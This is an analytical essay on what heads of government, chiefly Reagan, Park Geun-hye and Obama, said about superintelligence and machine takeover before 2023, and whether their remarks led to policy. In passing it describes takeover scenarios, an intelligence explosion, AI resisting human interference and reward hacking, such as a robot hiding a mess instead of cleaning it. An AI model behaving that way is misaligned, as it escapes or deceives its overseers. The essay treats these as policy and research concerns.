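# What heads of government said about superintelligence and machine takeover before 2023

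## Which remarks count, and how to tell a signal from a deflection

Before 2023, heads of government seldom spoke in public about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) might outthink people or escape human control. The best-known exceptions are US President Barack Obama in 2016, Russian President Vladimir Putin in 2017 and 2020, and British Prime Minister Boris Johnson in 2019. Advanced AI became an ordinary political subject after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

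The earlier remarks are few and short, and some are odd. It is easy to read a policy into them afterwards or to laugh them off. A remark is a signal if listeners could learn from it what a government would do, and a deflection if it eased the pressure on that government to act. It may also be neither.

### The terms

Nearly all the AI that people used in those years was specialised, or narrow, AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go or driving a car. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Russian officials usually call this "strong AI", often also implying that the machine teaches itself and outperforms people. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field.

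The argument that general AI might lead quickly to superintelligence goes back to the early AI researcher I. J. Good, according to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If it is not, the result may be machine takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes.

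### How the subject reached politicians

For decades most AI researchers avoided the subject of superintelligence, partly because early forecasts of human-level machines had failed and they feared for the field's respectability. Two developments brought it to politicians' attention between 2014 and 2016. Deep learning, a way of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to yield working products, and grander forecasts sounded less far-fetched. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom also published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about how a superintelligent machine might take over the world. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk added warnings that reached far more people than the book could, and Musk also made his case to Obama in person. Many researchers objected. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the worry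 distracted from discrimination that algorithms were already causing in workplaces, homes and courts. Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that it might. Baum observes that those who stressed near-term problems were welcomed in policy circles, and that many speakers at a series of AI events sponsored by the White House in 2016 took their side.

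### Whose words, and about what

In this report, a leader is a serving head of government, or a head of state who sets government policy, such as the president of the United States, Russia or France. Ministers, candidates and former presidents do not count, and neither does the British monarch, who reads the government's programme to Parliament but does not write it.

The report also has to limit which subjects count, because public talk about dangerous AI tends to mix several fears. One is that machines escape human control, in which case the people who built them lose along with everybody else. Another is that the machines work as intended and one state uses them to dominate the others. A third is that machines replace workers, while people still own and direct the machines. Remarks about the second or third fear are not about machine takeover, however alarming the language, because a foreign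 government or an employer ends up in charge. Autonomous weapons are a borderline case, and remarks about them count only when the speaker imagines the weapons escaping their commanders' control.

These fears call for different and sometimes opposite policies. A president who fears a rival's AI has a reason to build faster, while one who fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down or at least fund safety research. A national plan to catch up in AI may therefore be a good response to a remark about dominance without addressing one about takeover, and money to retrain displaced drivers addresses neither.

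### Signal, deflection or conversation

A signal is a remark from which listeners learn what a government is doing or will do. A deflection lowers the pressure to act by making a problem look remote or comic, or by turning attention elsewhere. A remark may also be neither, if the leader was only making conversation or a joke. Many people would take Johnson's line at the United Nations about Terminators that way. Economists and political scientists have worked for decades on how far to trust what people say when they risk little by saying it, though without AI in mind.

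Economists call such statements cheap talk, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when they can still convey information. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, while the employer, Rayco, thinks the two are equally likely. If Sally's ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. But if a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it paid better, she would claim high ability either way, and her claim would carry no information. Rayco would have to decide using the even odds it started with. It gains 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the easy job and 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, so it would give her the easy job, which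 has an expected value to Rayco of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

In politics, the interests of speaker and listeners usually overlap only in part. Say the truth is some level *t*, and the speaker would like listeners to believe something slightly higher, *t* + *b*. Listeners won't believe a precise claim, because they will discount it and the speaker will inflate it to make up for the discount. They can believe a vaguer one, because if the only choices are "low", "middling" and "high", the next category up may be too large an exaggeration to be worth making. The bigger *b* is, the vaguer the claim has to be before anyone can believe it. So a leader's remark can be vague and still informative. The bigger problem with remarks about superintelligence is that a politician may want to look far-sighted, or calm, whatever the government's plans are, just as a job applicant may want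 the better-paid job whether or not she is suited to it. Listeners also can't check a forecast about the distant future before the speaker leaves office.

Leaders can make their statements more credible by accepting a loss, either up front or if they back down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis between states as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The public at home punishes a leader who backs down, and this "audience cost" grows as the confrontation goes on. A public stand therefore gives the other side some evidence of what the leader will do. Fearon concludes that democracies, where the audience has more power to punish, should be able to signal more credibly than authoritarian states. His later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes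 this mechanism, called "tying hands", from "sinking costs", where a leader spends resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops. With AI, the closest equivalent to a sunk cost is money in a budget.

How much audiences punish leaders for breaking commitments is disputed. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of such punishment, and no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They argue that leaders avoid threats that bind them, and that publics care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. They also point out that nobody can hold a leader to a warning of unspecified consequences at an unspecified time. This is true even if Fearon is right about audiences, because his mechanism also needs a commitment clear enough to break. A leader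 who muses about machines outgrowing their makers commits the government to nothing, and probably few voters in 2016 or 2019 would have punished a leader for dropping the subject.

The case for reading some remarks as deflections rests on Murray Edelman's work on political symbols. His article *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes people's interest in resources from their interest in symbols which suggest that someone is suppressing a threat. People can go quiet because they have received the symbol, even if nothing tangible has changed. *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) gives the example of state commissions that supervise gas and electricity prices. Customers would protest if private companies raised their rates at will, but few protest when a commission approves the same increases, even though decades of studies found that the commissions gave consumers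 little protection. Edelman argues that reassurance works best when an issue is ambiguous and many people are anxious about it.

Edelman adds that misleading symbols need not be deliberate, and that the most powerful ones come from officials who believe in them. Calling a remark a deflection therefore does not imply bad faith. A leader who said in 2016 that superintelligence was too remote to worry about could have quoted Ng or Etzioni sincerely, and the remark would still have reduced the pressure to act.

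I would be wary of using this reading freely, if only because it requires some pressure to deflect. Edelman's cases involve mass anxiety over prices or pollution, whereas demand for action on superintelligence came mostly from some researchers, activists and celebrities. Talking about a subject can also backfire on anyone who wants it forgotten. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's State of the Union Address* (2016) cites an analysis of the president's annual speeches to Congress from 1946 to 2003, which found that every 50 words on an issue went with a 2 per cent rise in the public naming it as the country's most important problem. General talk without a recommendation could raise attention too. A leader who wanted to keep takeover off the agenda would probably have done better to say nothing.

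### How often speeches turn into laws

Knowing how often presidents' requests to Congress are enacted helps in judging a stray remark. The political scientists Donna Hoffman and Alison Howard have identified the specific requests to Congress in every State of the Union address since 1965 and checked whether Congress adopted each one in the following year. Dominican University of California's *ABC News Cites Professor Howard’s State of Union Studies* reports that, of 1,871 requests, Congress enacted 23.9 per cent in full and 13.3 per cent in part, while 62.7 per cent failed. The median address contained 33.5 requests, with a range from 5 in Obama's 2016 address to 87 in Bill Clinton's 2000 address. Success varied a good deal from year to year. Congress fully enacted a fifth of Donald Trump's requests in 2019 and none of his twelve in 2020.

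These are explicit requests, made in a scripted speech to the body that can grant them, and most still produced no result within a year. A lack of follow-through is therefore weak evidence that a leader was insincere.

British governments control Parliament more tightly, so one might expect a closer fit. *Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) compares the policy topics in the Speech from the Throne with those in Acts of Parliament from 1911 to 2008. The speech's topics carried over into legislation, and the link grew stronger over the period under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and others. This measure is looser than the American one because it matches topics rather than individual promises.

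### Four tests

Applied to a leader's remark about superintelligence or takeover, all this comes down to four questions.

1. Was the remark scripted? Officials usually see a prepared text before the leader reads it out, so it is a better guide to what a government has agreed than an answer to an interviewer. Speechwriters also write jokes, of course.
2. Did it name an act? "We will fund research on this" gives people something to check. "We should think about this" hardly does.
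3. Did follow-through come within about two years? Follow-through means a document, budget, meeting, office or rule that takes up the point of the remark. Hoffman and Howard allow Congress one year, but a new office or a national strategy can take longer than a bill that is ready for a vote. Much beyond two years, too many other causes crowd in. Budgets and binding rules deserve more weight than documents, because an office or a strategy can itself be the kind of reassurance that Edelman described.
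4. Did the leader return to the subject unprompted? Leaders have little time and many subjects. Someone who raises takeover again without a question from a journalist or a student probably cares about it, though caring is still some way short of a policy.

The second and third questions are the most relevant to whether a remark was a signal. Calling a remark a deflection requires evidence that somebody was pressing for action and that the remark made the problem look distant or funny, or changed the subject. If the evidence supports neither reading, it is sensible to treat the remark as conversation by default.

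Even when a policy clearly follows through on a remark, the remark may not have caused it. The Congressional Research Service points out that presidents often use the State of the Union to back policies that Congress is already considering. Similarly, a leader may talk about AI because officials are already drafting a strategy. That remark would be a good signal of the coming policy without having caused it. News coverage, a rival country's plans or a striking demonstration of AI may also prompt the speech and the policy separately. Better evidence of causation would be a draft that officials began only after the leader spoke, or an official's account of being told to act on the speech. If governments whose leaders made no such remarks published much the same strategies in the same years, the remark probably made little difference.

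## Before Obama: a film, an essay and a game of Go

Leaders met the idea of uncontrolled machines in theatres and cinemas decades before researchers raised it with them. The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s. Its manufactured workers are cleverer than their makers, and the conflict between the two ends in bloodshed. The play was a sensation and was translated into more than 30 languages, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*.

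Winston Churchill mentioned Čapek's play in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), an essay on where science was taking the world. In a passage that Futility Closet (2011) reprints, he recalled that the play had surprised London a few years earlier, and thought people might well be able to produce such beings within fifty years. He expected them to be grown under glass rather than built. He was alarmed that the Soviet Union might want a race of workers with no idea in their heads except obedience to the state. His fear of docile creatures in the hands of a hostile government is almost the reverse of the rebellion in Čapek's play.

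Churchill was also out of office. *Popular Mechanics* ran the essay in March 1932 with a byline introducing him as a former chancellor of the exchequer, according to Mental Floss' *Winston Churchill's 1932 Predictions for 50 Years Hence*. He did not become prime minister until 1940. The essay shows what an imaginative politician could picture in 1931, but it is not evidence of British policy.

### Reagan watches *WarGames*

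Half a century later, a film about a dangerous computer reached a serving president, and a policy followed. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since boyhood through his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls telephoning the first lady's office to arrange a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) dates the screening to Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after the film opened.

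In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased games dials into a military computer. The government has given this computer control of the nuclear missiles, over the objections of the general in charge, because too many officers refused to launch in a drill. The boy starts what he thinks is a game. The computer can't tell the game from a real war, and it continues towards a launch after everyone involved wants it to stop. The film therefore shows two separate dangers, that an outsider can get into the system and that the people in charge can't stop it.

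The following Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to talk about nuclear arms. Kaplan (2016) describes the meeting in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, drawing on interviews and Reagan Library documents. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out. A week later he told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

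Reagan did not mention any of this in his diary. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for the weekend of the screening covers horse riding, a thunderstorm and a steak cooked on hot coals. On 8 June he wrote about arms negotiations, the Philadelphia 76ers and his poll numbers. He did sometimes record films that shook him. In October he wrote that *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". But he kept the diary brief, and Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, also says in the oral history that Reagan mentioned *WarGames* to the congressmen. The exchange with Vessey probably happened much as Kaplan tells it, though later accounts may exaggerate how much the film affected Reagan.

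It is less clear which of the film's two dangers Reagan had in mind. Kaplan quotes him only as asking "Could something like this really happen?" and adds in his own words that the question was whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents both questions as Reagan's own words. Weinberg remembers that Nancy Reagan had asked nearly the same question when the film ended at Camp David, and he took her to mean a computer malfunction that almost causes a nuclear disaster.

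### What NSDD-145 did

Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence. Latham had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he reasoned that other countries could do the same to America. His answer was therefore about break-ins. It did not address whether the armed forces should let a computer launch missiles, because nuclear command was someone else's responsibility.

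On 17 September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive government data in proportion to the threat. The government would encourage and advise private companies, and sometimes help them.

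Reagan set up a steering group to run all this, chaired by the national security adviser and including the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense. The assistant secretary who held Latham's post led a working committee below it. The director of the NSA became "national manager", with authority to test government systems for weaknesses and set minimum security standards.

The directive lists foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the threats. The released text, which is partly redacted, contains nothing about a computer acting against its operators' wishes. NSDD-145 therefore counts as follow-through on Reagan's question only if he was asking about intruders.

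The film also warned against taking people out of the loop. Lasker says that General James Hartinger, who ran the air defence headquarters shown in the film, liked this message in the script because the Pentagon kept pressing him to speed things up by removing people. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero, claims that the authorities put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film. He gives no evidence for this, and NSDD-145 contains none.

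### How much the film had to do with it

Kaplan presents the directive as the eventual result of Reagan's question. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates that account. It contains an early draft of the directive and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the Carter administration's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The note doesn't mention the film or any question from the president.

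The dates still fit Kaplan's account, since the group met 12 weeks after Reagan spoke to Vessey. One detail also fits, because Reagan had asked about computers and the CIA officer remarked that adding them ("automated information systems") to the old policy changed its scope significantly. But the NSA had its own reasons to want the change. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page of documents collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quotes a memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency "engineered" the directive. Most likely, Reagan's curiosity gave the NSA and Latham an opening, and they used it to put forward a plan they already favoured.

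Representative Jack Brooks of Texas soon objected that the classified directive gave a role in civilian and commercial computing to the NSA, whose charter barred it from spying on Americans. He won passage of a law overriding that part of the directive. In October 1986 the steering group issued the NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), the second in a numbered series of policies under NSDD-145, so the oral history's claim that privacy concerns kept the new committee from ever forming goes too far. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the subject then dropped out of high politics for about a dozen years, until real intrusions under Bill Clinton shocked officials who had never heard of the directive or had forgotten it.

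The film also influenced Congress. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer specialising in technology and privacy, points out in the oral history that committees watched clips from it in hearings on the first federal anti-hacking provisions, which became part of a crime bill in 1984. Those provisions led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American law against people who break into computers.

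Reagan's question does badly on two of the four tests in the previous section, because he asked it off the cuff and named no act. It still produced a directive because he asked a general, who had to come back with an answer, while people who hear a public warning are free to ignore it. Inside the government the question worked much like an order, but it had no value as a signal to outsiders, who didn't hear it and couldn't have guessed a policy from it if they had.

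### Bill Joy's essay and Bill Clinton

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000), which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired President Clinton's advisory committee on information technology. He said his unease began when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, reported that the essay was attracting a lot of attention and that Joy had raised the same worries at forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute.

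Clinton spoke to the Aspen Institute in California on 3 March 2000, around the time the essay appeared, which gave him a chance to respond to it. It is unclear whether he did, there or anywhere else, so the episode can't count as a leader's remark.

### AlphaGo and a trillion won

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo was a specialised AI that could only play Go, but the result upset many South Koreans. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* mentions headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said many people had spent the evening drinking.

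President Park Geun-hye responded on 17 March, two days after the last game, at a meeting with officials and AI experts that The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls hastily arranged. She said AI could be "a blessing for human society", in remarks that Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes from the journal *Nature*. She said the country was "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time.

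Park's government promised 1 trillion won for AI research over five years, about $840 million according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Part of the money would support a research institute that private companies were setting up near Seoul. Park also announced a council of about 20 officials and civilian experts, which she would chair, to overhaul how the country ran its research.

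Park sent a clear signal of industrial policy by naming a sum and a new body, both of which listeners could check on. The signal had nothing to do with keeping machines under control. The plan was to build more AI faster, because Koreans feared that they were falling behind in an important industry, although the website Gizmodo ran the story under the headline *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*.

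The match wasn't the only reason for the plan either. Gizmodo Australia reported that the institute, backed by Samsung and LG, was already being planned. Within a year Park had lost power in a corruption scandal. In 2017 Korea Exposé put her government's spending on joint public-private AI projects at 20.2 billion won, about a fiftieth of the promised total, although that figure covers only one kind of project. The government had also planned to train 6,500 experts in new industries.

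Fortune (2016) reported on 31 March that a Chinese computer Go team intended to challenge AlphaGo before the end of the year. Like the Korean plan, the challenge was an attempt to match Google. The news came from a Beijing forum on what its organisers called the "War between Man and Machine".

### Fiction as a prompt to policy

*WarGames* is a favourite example of science fiction changing policy, but it is easy to draw too much from it. The Reagans saw more than 300 films at Camp David and the White House, according to a list from the Reagan Library. In June 1986 they watched *Short Circuit*, a comedy about a military robot that comes to life and runs away from its makers, which nobody credits with prompting a directive. Weinberg insists that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before. He may well be right about those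 views, but Reagan probably had no settled opinion on computer security for a film to change.

*WarGames* stood out because of the expert behind it, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the military. In a 1967 paper, Ware had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer and move around in it. The managers of the Pentagon's new network found the warning inconvenient and went ahead anyway. In about 1980 Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He said it was, because some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware also sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. When Reagan asked whether the film could come true, the question went to a man who had known for years that it could.

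David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". Experts help make a frightening film in the hope that the public or the government will act on the danger. His other examples include *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, whose scientific advisers wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an asteroid hitting Earth. In such cases the film draws attention to a problem that specialists have already defined, and the specialists supply the remedy.

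In 1983, specialists and a powerful agency were already concerned with computer break-ins, and a policy was in draft. The danger of a machine that won't stop had little support beyond a good plot. Fiction could bring that danger to a president's attention, but it couldn't provide officials whose job was to deal with it. Obama later mentioned *The Matrix*, and Johnson *The Terminator*, in public settings where nobody had to report back a week later.

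## Obama in 2016: general AI as a distant prospect

Obama made his best-known remarks about machines outgrowing people in an interview that *WIRED* published online on 12 October 2016, three months before he left office. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and picked Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI, according to MIT News. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated. Futurism's *Obama* reports that they spoke in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August.

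The White House released a report on AI with the same date, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Most of what Obama told *WIRED* about general AI also appears in the report in drier language, so his casual remarks can be checked against what officials had agreed on in writing.

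### *The Matrix* and the science advisers

Obama first distinguished "generalized" from "specialized" AI, a distinction he thought many of the magazine's readers already knew, according to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*. General AI was the kind people heard about in science fiction. In Obama's version of the plot, reported in Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA*, computers become smarter than people and conclude that people aren't much use. Then they are either "drugging us to keep us fat and happy" or keeping us in the Matrix, the simulated world where machines imprison humanity in the 1999 film.

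Obama had the impression from talking to his top science advisers that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". He thought the scenario was still worth considering because it stretches the imagination and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialised AI.

This was Hollywood's version of the danger. Researchers who worried about superintelligence thought a machine could do harm without forming a low opinion of humanity. That summer the White House had asked the public for comments on AI, and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford replied with a list of research topics. They included how to stop an algorithm from doing damage by taking its objective too literally, and how to remove its incentive to resist when people interfere with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep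 very capable AI safe, excerpted the list in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI also notes that the *WIRED* conversation touched on Bostrom's book. Obama could therefore have given the more serious account of the danger, but he chose to be funny, perhaps because he was talking to a magazine.

Obama was more interested in specialised AI, which he said was already "seeping into our lives" without our noticing. He thought it could bring great prosperity, but that it could also eliminate jobs, hold down wages and increase inequality. These serious concerns were about the economy rather than machine takeover.

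### Hackers before rogue machines

Obama then described an algorithm that somebody has told to "go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles". He said that if that is its only job, and it teaches itself and is very effective, "then you've got problems".

Obama's example resembles *WarGames* and has the same ambiguity. A self-teaching program that pursues a single goal sounds like the machine that won't stop, but in Obama's story the program is obeying a person's order. He resolved the ambiguity in his next remark, which Uproxx quotes. His directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". They should worry instead about hostile states or other groups breaking into systems. Obama had both dangers in mind and put intruders first, whereas Reagan had left it unclear which one he meant.

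When Obama spoke of this directive, he was probably summing up a general instruction about priorities rather than quoting a document he had signed. In print he introduces it with "I think my directive to my national security team is", and in the video, which Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) transcribes, he says "part of my directive". He also ranks one worry below another without dismissing it ("as much") and presents the ranking as temporary ("yet").

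He added that the problem was not conceptually different from much of the cybersecurity work the government was already doing, according to the longer extract in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*. The comparison implies that if dangerous AI is mainly a better tool for hackers, the agencies that deal with hackers can deal with it, and no new office is necessary.

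Obama did suggest that those agencies should change how they thought. He compared the problem to pandemics in a passage that Schneier (2016) reprinted on his security blog in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*. Walls can't keep out an airborne flu, he said, so governments need health systems everywhere, triggers that show when a disease is emerging, and ways to make vaccines quickly. He thought this model could help with cybersecurity and "the AI threats".

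### Benchmarks for the grandchildren

Obama saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI developing on the horizon. If people could see it approaching over three decades, or five, or "whatever the latest estimates are", he said, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". He added that it might never come, because some people argued that the problem was much harder than it looked. MIRI reprints the whole passage.

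This plan is reasonable if warning signs appear before general AI arrives, and appear early enough for people to act on them. Obama assumed both. I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines counts against the second assumption, because it implies that the last stage of development could be very short. Obama also did not say who would choose the benchmarks or what anyone should do when one was reached.

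In the same passage, Obama mentioned that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", who were concerned about the superintelligent machine. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, reports a tweet in which Musk said he had used his only one-to-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation rather than to promote Tesla and SpaceX. Mollman adds that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, though Musk did not say whether that was the meeting. The account is Musk's alone, and he gave it years later, when he was again campaigning for regulation. But Obama's reference to Musk confirms that the worry had reached him directly.

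### How officials wrote the White House report

The council had set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in May 2016. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSA, and from several White House offices, including the National Security Council.

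The White House science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners. It also issued the request for comments in June and published the 161 responses on 6 September. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the covering letter.

The council's best-known forecast is in the letter, where Holdren and Smith thought it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or above that of humans within 20 years, or by 2036. In the body of the report, the council endorsed what it called the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Obama gave the same estimate when he said "reasonably long way", but he didn't specify a number of years.

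The evidence in the report doesn't support that much confidence. According to a footnote, experts' estimates for the arrival of general AI range from 2030 to centuries away. The council also cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Holdren and Smith thought it very unlikely by 2036, only four years earlier. The survey and their forecast could both be right, but only if that half expected nearly all the chance of success to fall in the last few years before 2040, or if the other half were far more sceptical and had better judgement.

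The council had reason to side with the sceptics. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and that it took 40. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. But in the same footnote it mentioned a study that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That is a reason to distrust any 20-year forecast, including the council's own.

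### Would the right policy be the same either way?

The report's page on superintelligence is franker than the interview. The council described the idea of an intelligence explosion and acknowledged that, in the worst version, humans might go extinct. It noted that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to these fears, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

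The council's main argument was that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It wrote that the best preparation for extreme risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that is right, officials don't need to settle the argument between Bostrom and his critics before deciding what to do next.

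Some of the public responses support the council. The Future of Humanity Institute's topics for addressing long-term concerns included "scalable oversight", supervising a system when people can check only a little of what it does, and "reward hacking", when a system scores well without doing the job. Alex Kozak of X, Google's former experimental laboratory, listed the same two topics among the problems to solve for safer everyday products. A cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up is a nuisance now, but the same fault in a much more capable machine could be a disaster, and research on the first problem might also help with the second.

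The claim is too strong for policy as a whole, though. Suppose a measure costs *c* and brings ordinary benefits *b*, plus a further benefit *d* if the fears are justified, which has probability *p*. A government that ignores the fears adopts the measure when *b* is greater than *c*. A government that takes them into account adopts it when *b* + *pd* is greater than *c*. Their policies therefore differ on any measure whose cost lies between *b* and *b* + *pd*. For example, suppose a measure costs 10 and brings ordinary benefits of 6, with a 5 per cent chance of a further benefit of 200. Its expected benefit is 16, so only the second government adopts it.

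In 2016, requiring AI companies to report their progress towards general AI could easily have been a burden with few everyday benefits, but it would have been valuable if a company got close. The council asked industry to keep the government informed but did not propose making this compulsory.

The two governments might even want opposite things on some policies. The council recommended a steady increase in spending on AI research, especially basic and long-term research. It quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Obama made a similar argument to *WIRED*, saying that the space programme had once taken half a per cent of national income, which would be about $80 billion a year for AI, and that the government was probably spending less than a billion. (The council put unclassified spending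 at about $1.1 billion in 2015.) Faster progress is good if superintelligence is a fantasy, but if it isn't, faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control it, unless safety research speeds up at least as much.

Later sceptics of superintelligence did not defend the council's argument either. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) agrees with the council that governments should concentrate on existing problems, but because attention and money are limited and policies designed for superintelligence have serious drawbacks. One of his examples is requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced system, which would hurt small firms and open-source developers. He is objecting to measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, and if such measures exist, the right policies depend on whether the fears are justified.

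The council limited its claim to the near and medium term, which makes much of it defensible. If general AI was at least 20 years away, worriers and sceptics might well have favoured much the same preparations for the first few years. But the argument, which was supposed to hold whoever was right about superintelligence, then depends on the sceptics being right about the date.

### Watching for milestones

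The government was relying on having plenty of time, so officials asked researchers at the workshops how they would recognise that general AI was approaching. The researchers gave three kinds of answer.

Some researchers would look for single systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced the separate methods AI then used for different problems. The rest named specific technical obstacles, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The council gave the example of a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

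The report therefore recommended that the subcommittee monitor AI, keep its list of milestones up to date and report regularly to senior members of the administration. It also recommended that the government watch progress in other countries and that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones it expected to reach soon. The council foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

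These milestones are Obama's benchmarks under another name, and they are the closest thing to follow-through on his remark. They are also rather limited. The council attached no action to any milestone, so an official who learned that a machine had passed one would have found no guidance in the report. The council also set no budget or deadline for the monitoring it recommended. The subcommittee was to report to senior officials but only to "consider" informing the public.

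Donald Trump took office 100 days after the report's date, and it is unclear whether the subcommittee ever gave the new administration a report on milestones. Because the system was mostly internal, outsiders were unlikely to notice if it lapsed. For the next generation to see something coming, someone had to have the job of watching for it, but Obama left only a recommendation to an administration of the other party.

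### What experts made of the report

MIRI called the White House document "very promising", although it gave superintelligence little weight in policy. The document gave a page of serious treatment to a subject that MIRI was used to hearing called science fiction. MIRI was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council had also discussed technical safety problems that MIRI cared about, and cited a paper on failed AI predictions that MIRI had been involved in.

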